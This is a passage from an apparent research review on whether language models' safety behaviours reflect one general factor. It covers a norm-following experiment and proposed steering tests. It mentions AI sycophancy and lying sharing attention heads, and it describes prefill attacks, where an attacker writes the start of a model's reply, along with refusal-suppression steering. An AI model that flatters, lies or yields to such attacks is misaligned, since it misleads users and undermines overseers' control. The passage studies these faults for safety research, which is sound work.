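The results are less even than a general readiness to follow norms should produce, but differences in difficulty explain much of the variation. Adding a symbol takes one edit, while avoiding "and" requires attention throughout the message. Some messages may also have had three paragraphs by accident.

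Difficulty cannot explain the differences between near-identical rules. In one design with Qwen3 8B as the editor, 62% of messages began with "gramblix" when the rule required it, but only 1.6% began with "zorbax" when the rule required that instead. Wynn and colleagues suspect that how the model splits words into tokens, its stock phrases and the particular discussions it saw can matter as much as the rule itself.

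Of the three editing models, Gemma 4 31B followed the conventions 69% of the time, and the other two about 35%. It was better at both single insertions and repeated words, so success on even these meaningless conventions would correlate positively across the three models. The common cause is more likely to be skill at spotting and copying patterns than respect for rules.

A further experiment supports that explanation. The researchers gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced, such as using a star symbol. Editing models that followed the real norm better also copied more of these irrelevant habits. Children also copy pointless actions, but do so less when copying has a drawback. The researchers added a drawback by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Gemma 4 31B went on copying, and both its accuracy and its norm-following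 fell by more than half.

The study tests whether models can discover a rule, not whether they are willing to follow one they already know. Still, its results show no sign of a general readiness to follow norms, and the closest thing to a general tendency was imitation. This fits with what Heo and colleagues found, that probes for compliance with some kinds of instruction failed on new kinds.

### Steering one behaviour and comparing the rest

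Experiments within one model can show how faults are connected inside it, which correlations across models can't. Fine-tuning a model on one fault can produce others, and sycophancy and lying share attention heads. Neither result shows that the general factor across models corresponds to a direction inside them.

To test that connection, researchers could steer a single model along its direction for one behaviour, such as honesty, and measure the change in all the others, dividing each change by how much the measured behaviour varies across models. If the general factor reflects one axis inside the model, the other behaviours should move in proportion to their correlations with the steered one. In Petrova and Burden's data, the general factor correlates at 0.90 with resistance to boundary erosion and at 0.49 with resistance to prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of the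 model's reply. Steering towards honesty should then improve the first nearly twice as much as the second. There is no reason to expect this ratio if developers' care or the judge's taste produced the factor.

The researchers would have to rule out a loss of fluency, as in any steering test, because here it could look like a general factor. Having people or several judge models score the answers would also keep one judge's bias from producing the same pattern twice.

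*SteeringSafety* comes closest to this test, though it did not compare side effects with correlations across models. Steering that suppressed refusal severely damaged judgments of everyday morality in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly affected them in Qwen-2.5-7B. A single table of correlations would give the same prediction for both models, so it would be wrong for at least one. Both models are small, and the proportions might hold better in larger ones. Llama-3.3-70B would be a good model to test first, because it is one of the 24 models that Petrova and Burden scored, their scenarios are public, and Herbster and colleagues have already found an honesty direction that changes its behaviour.
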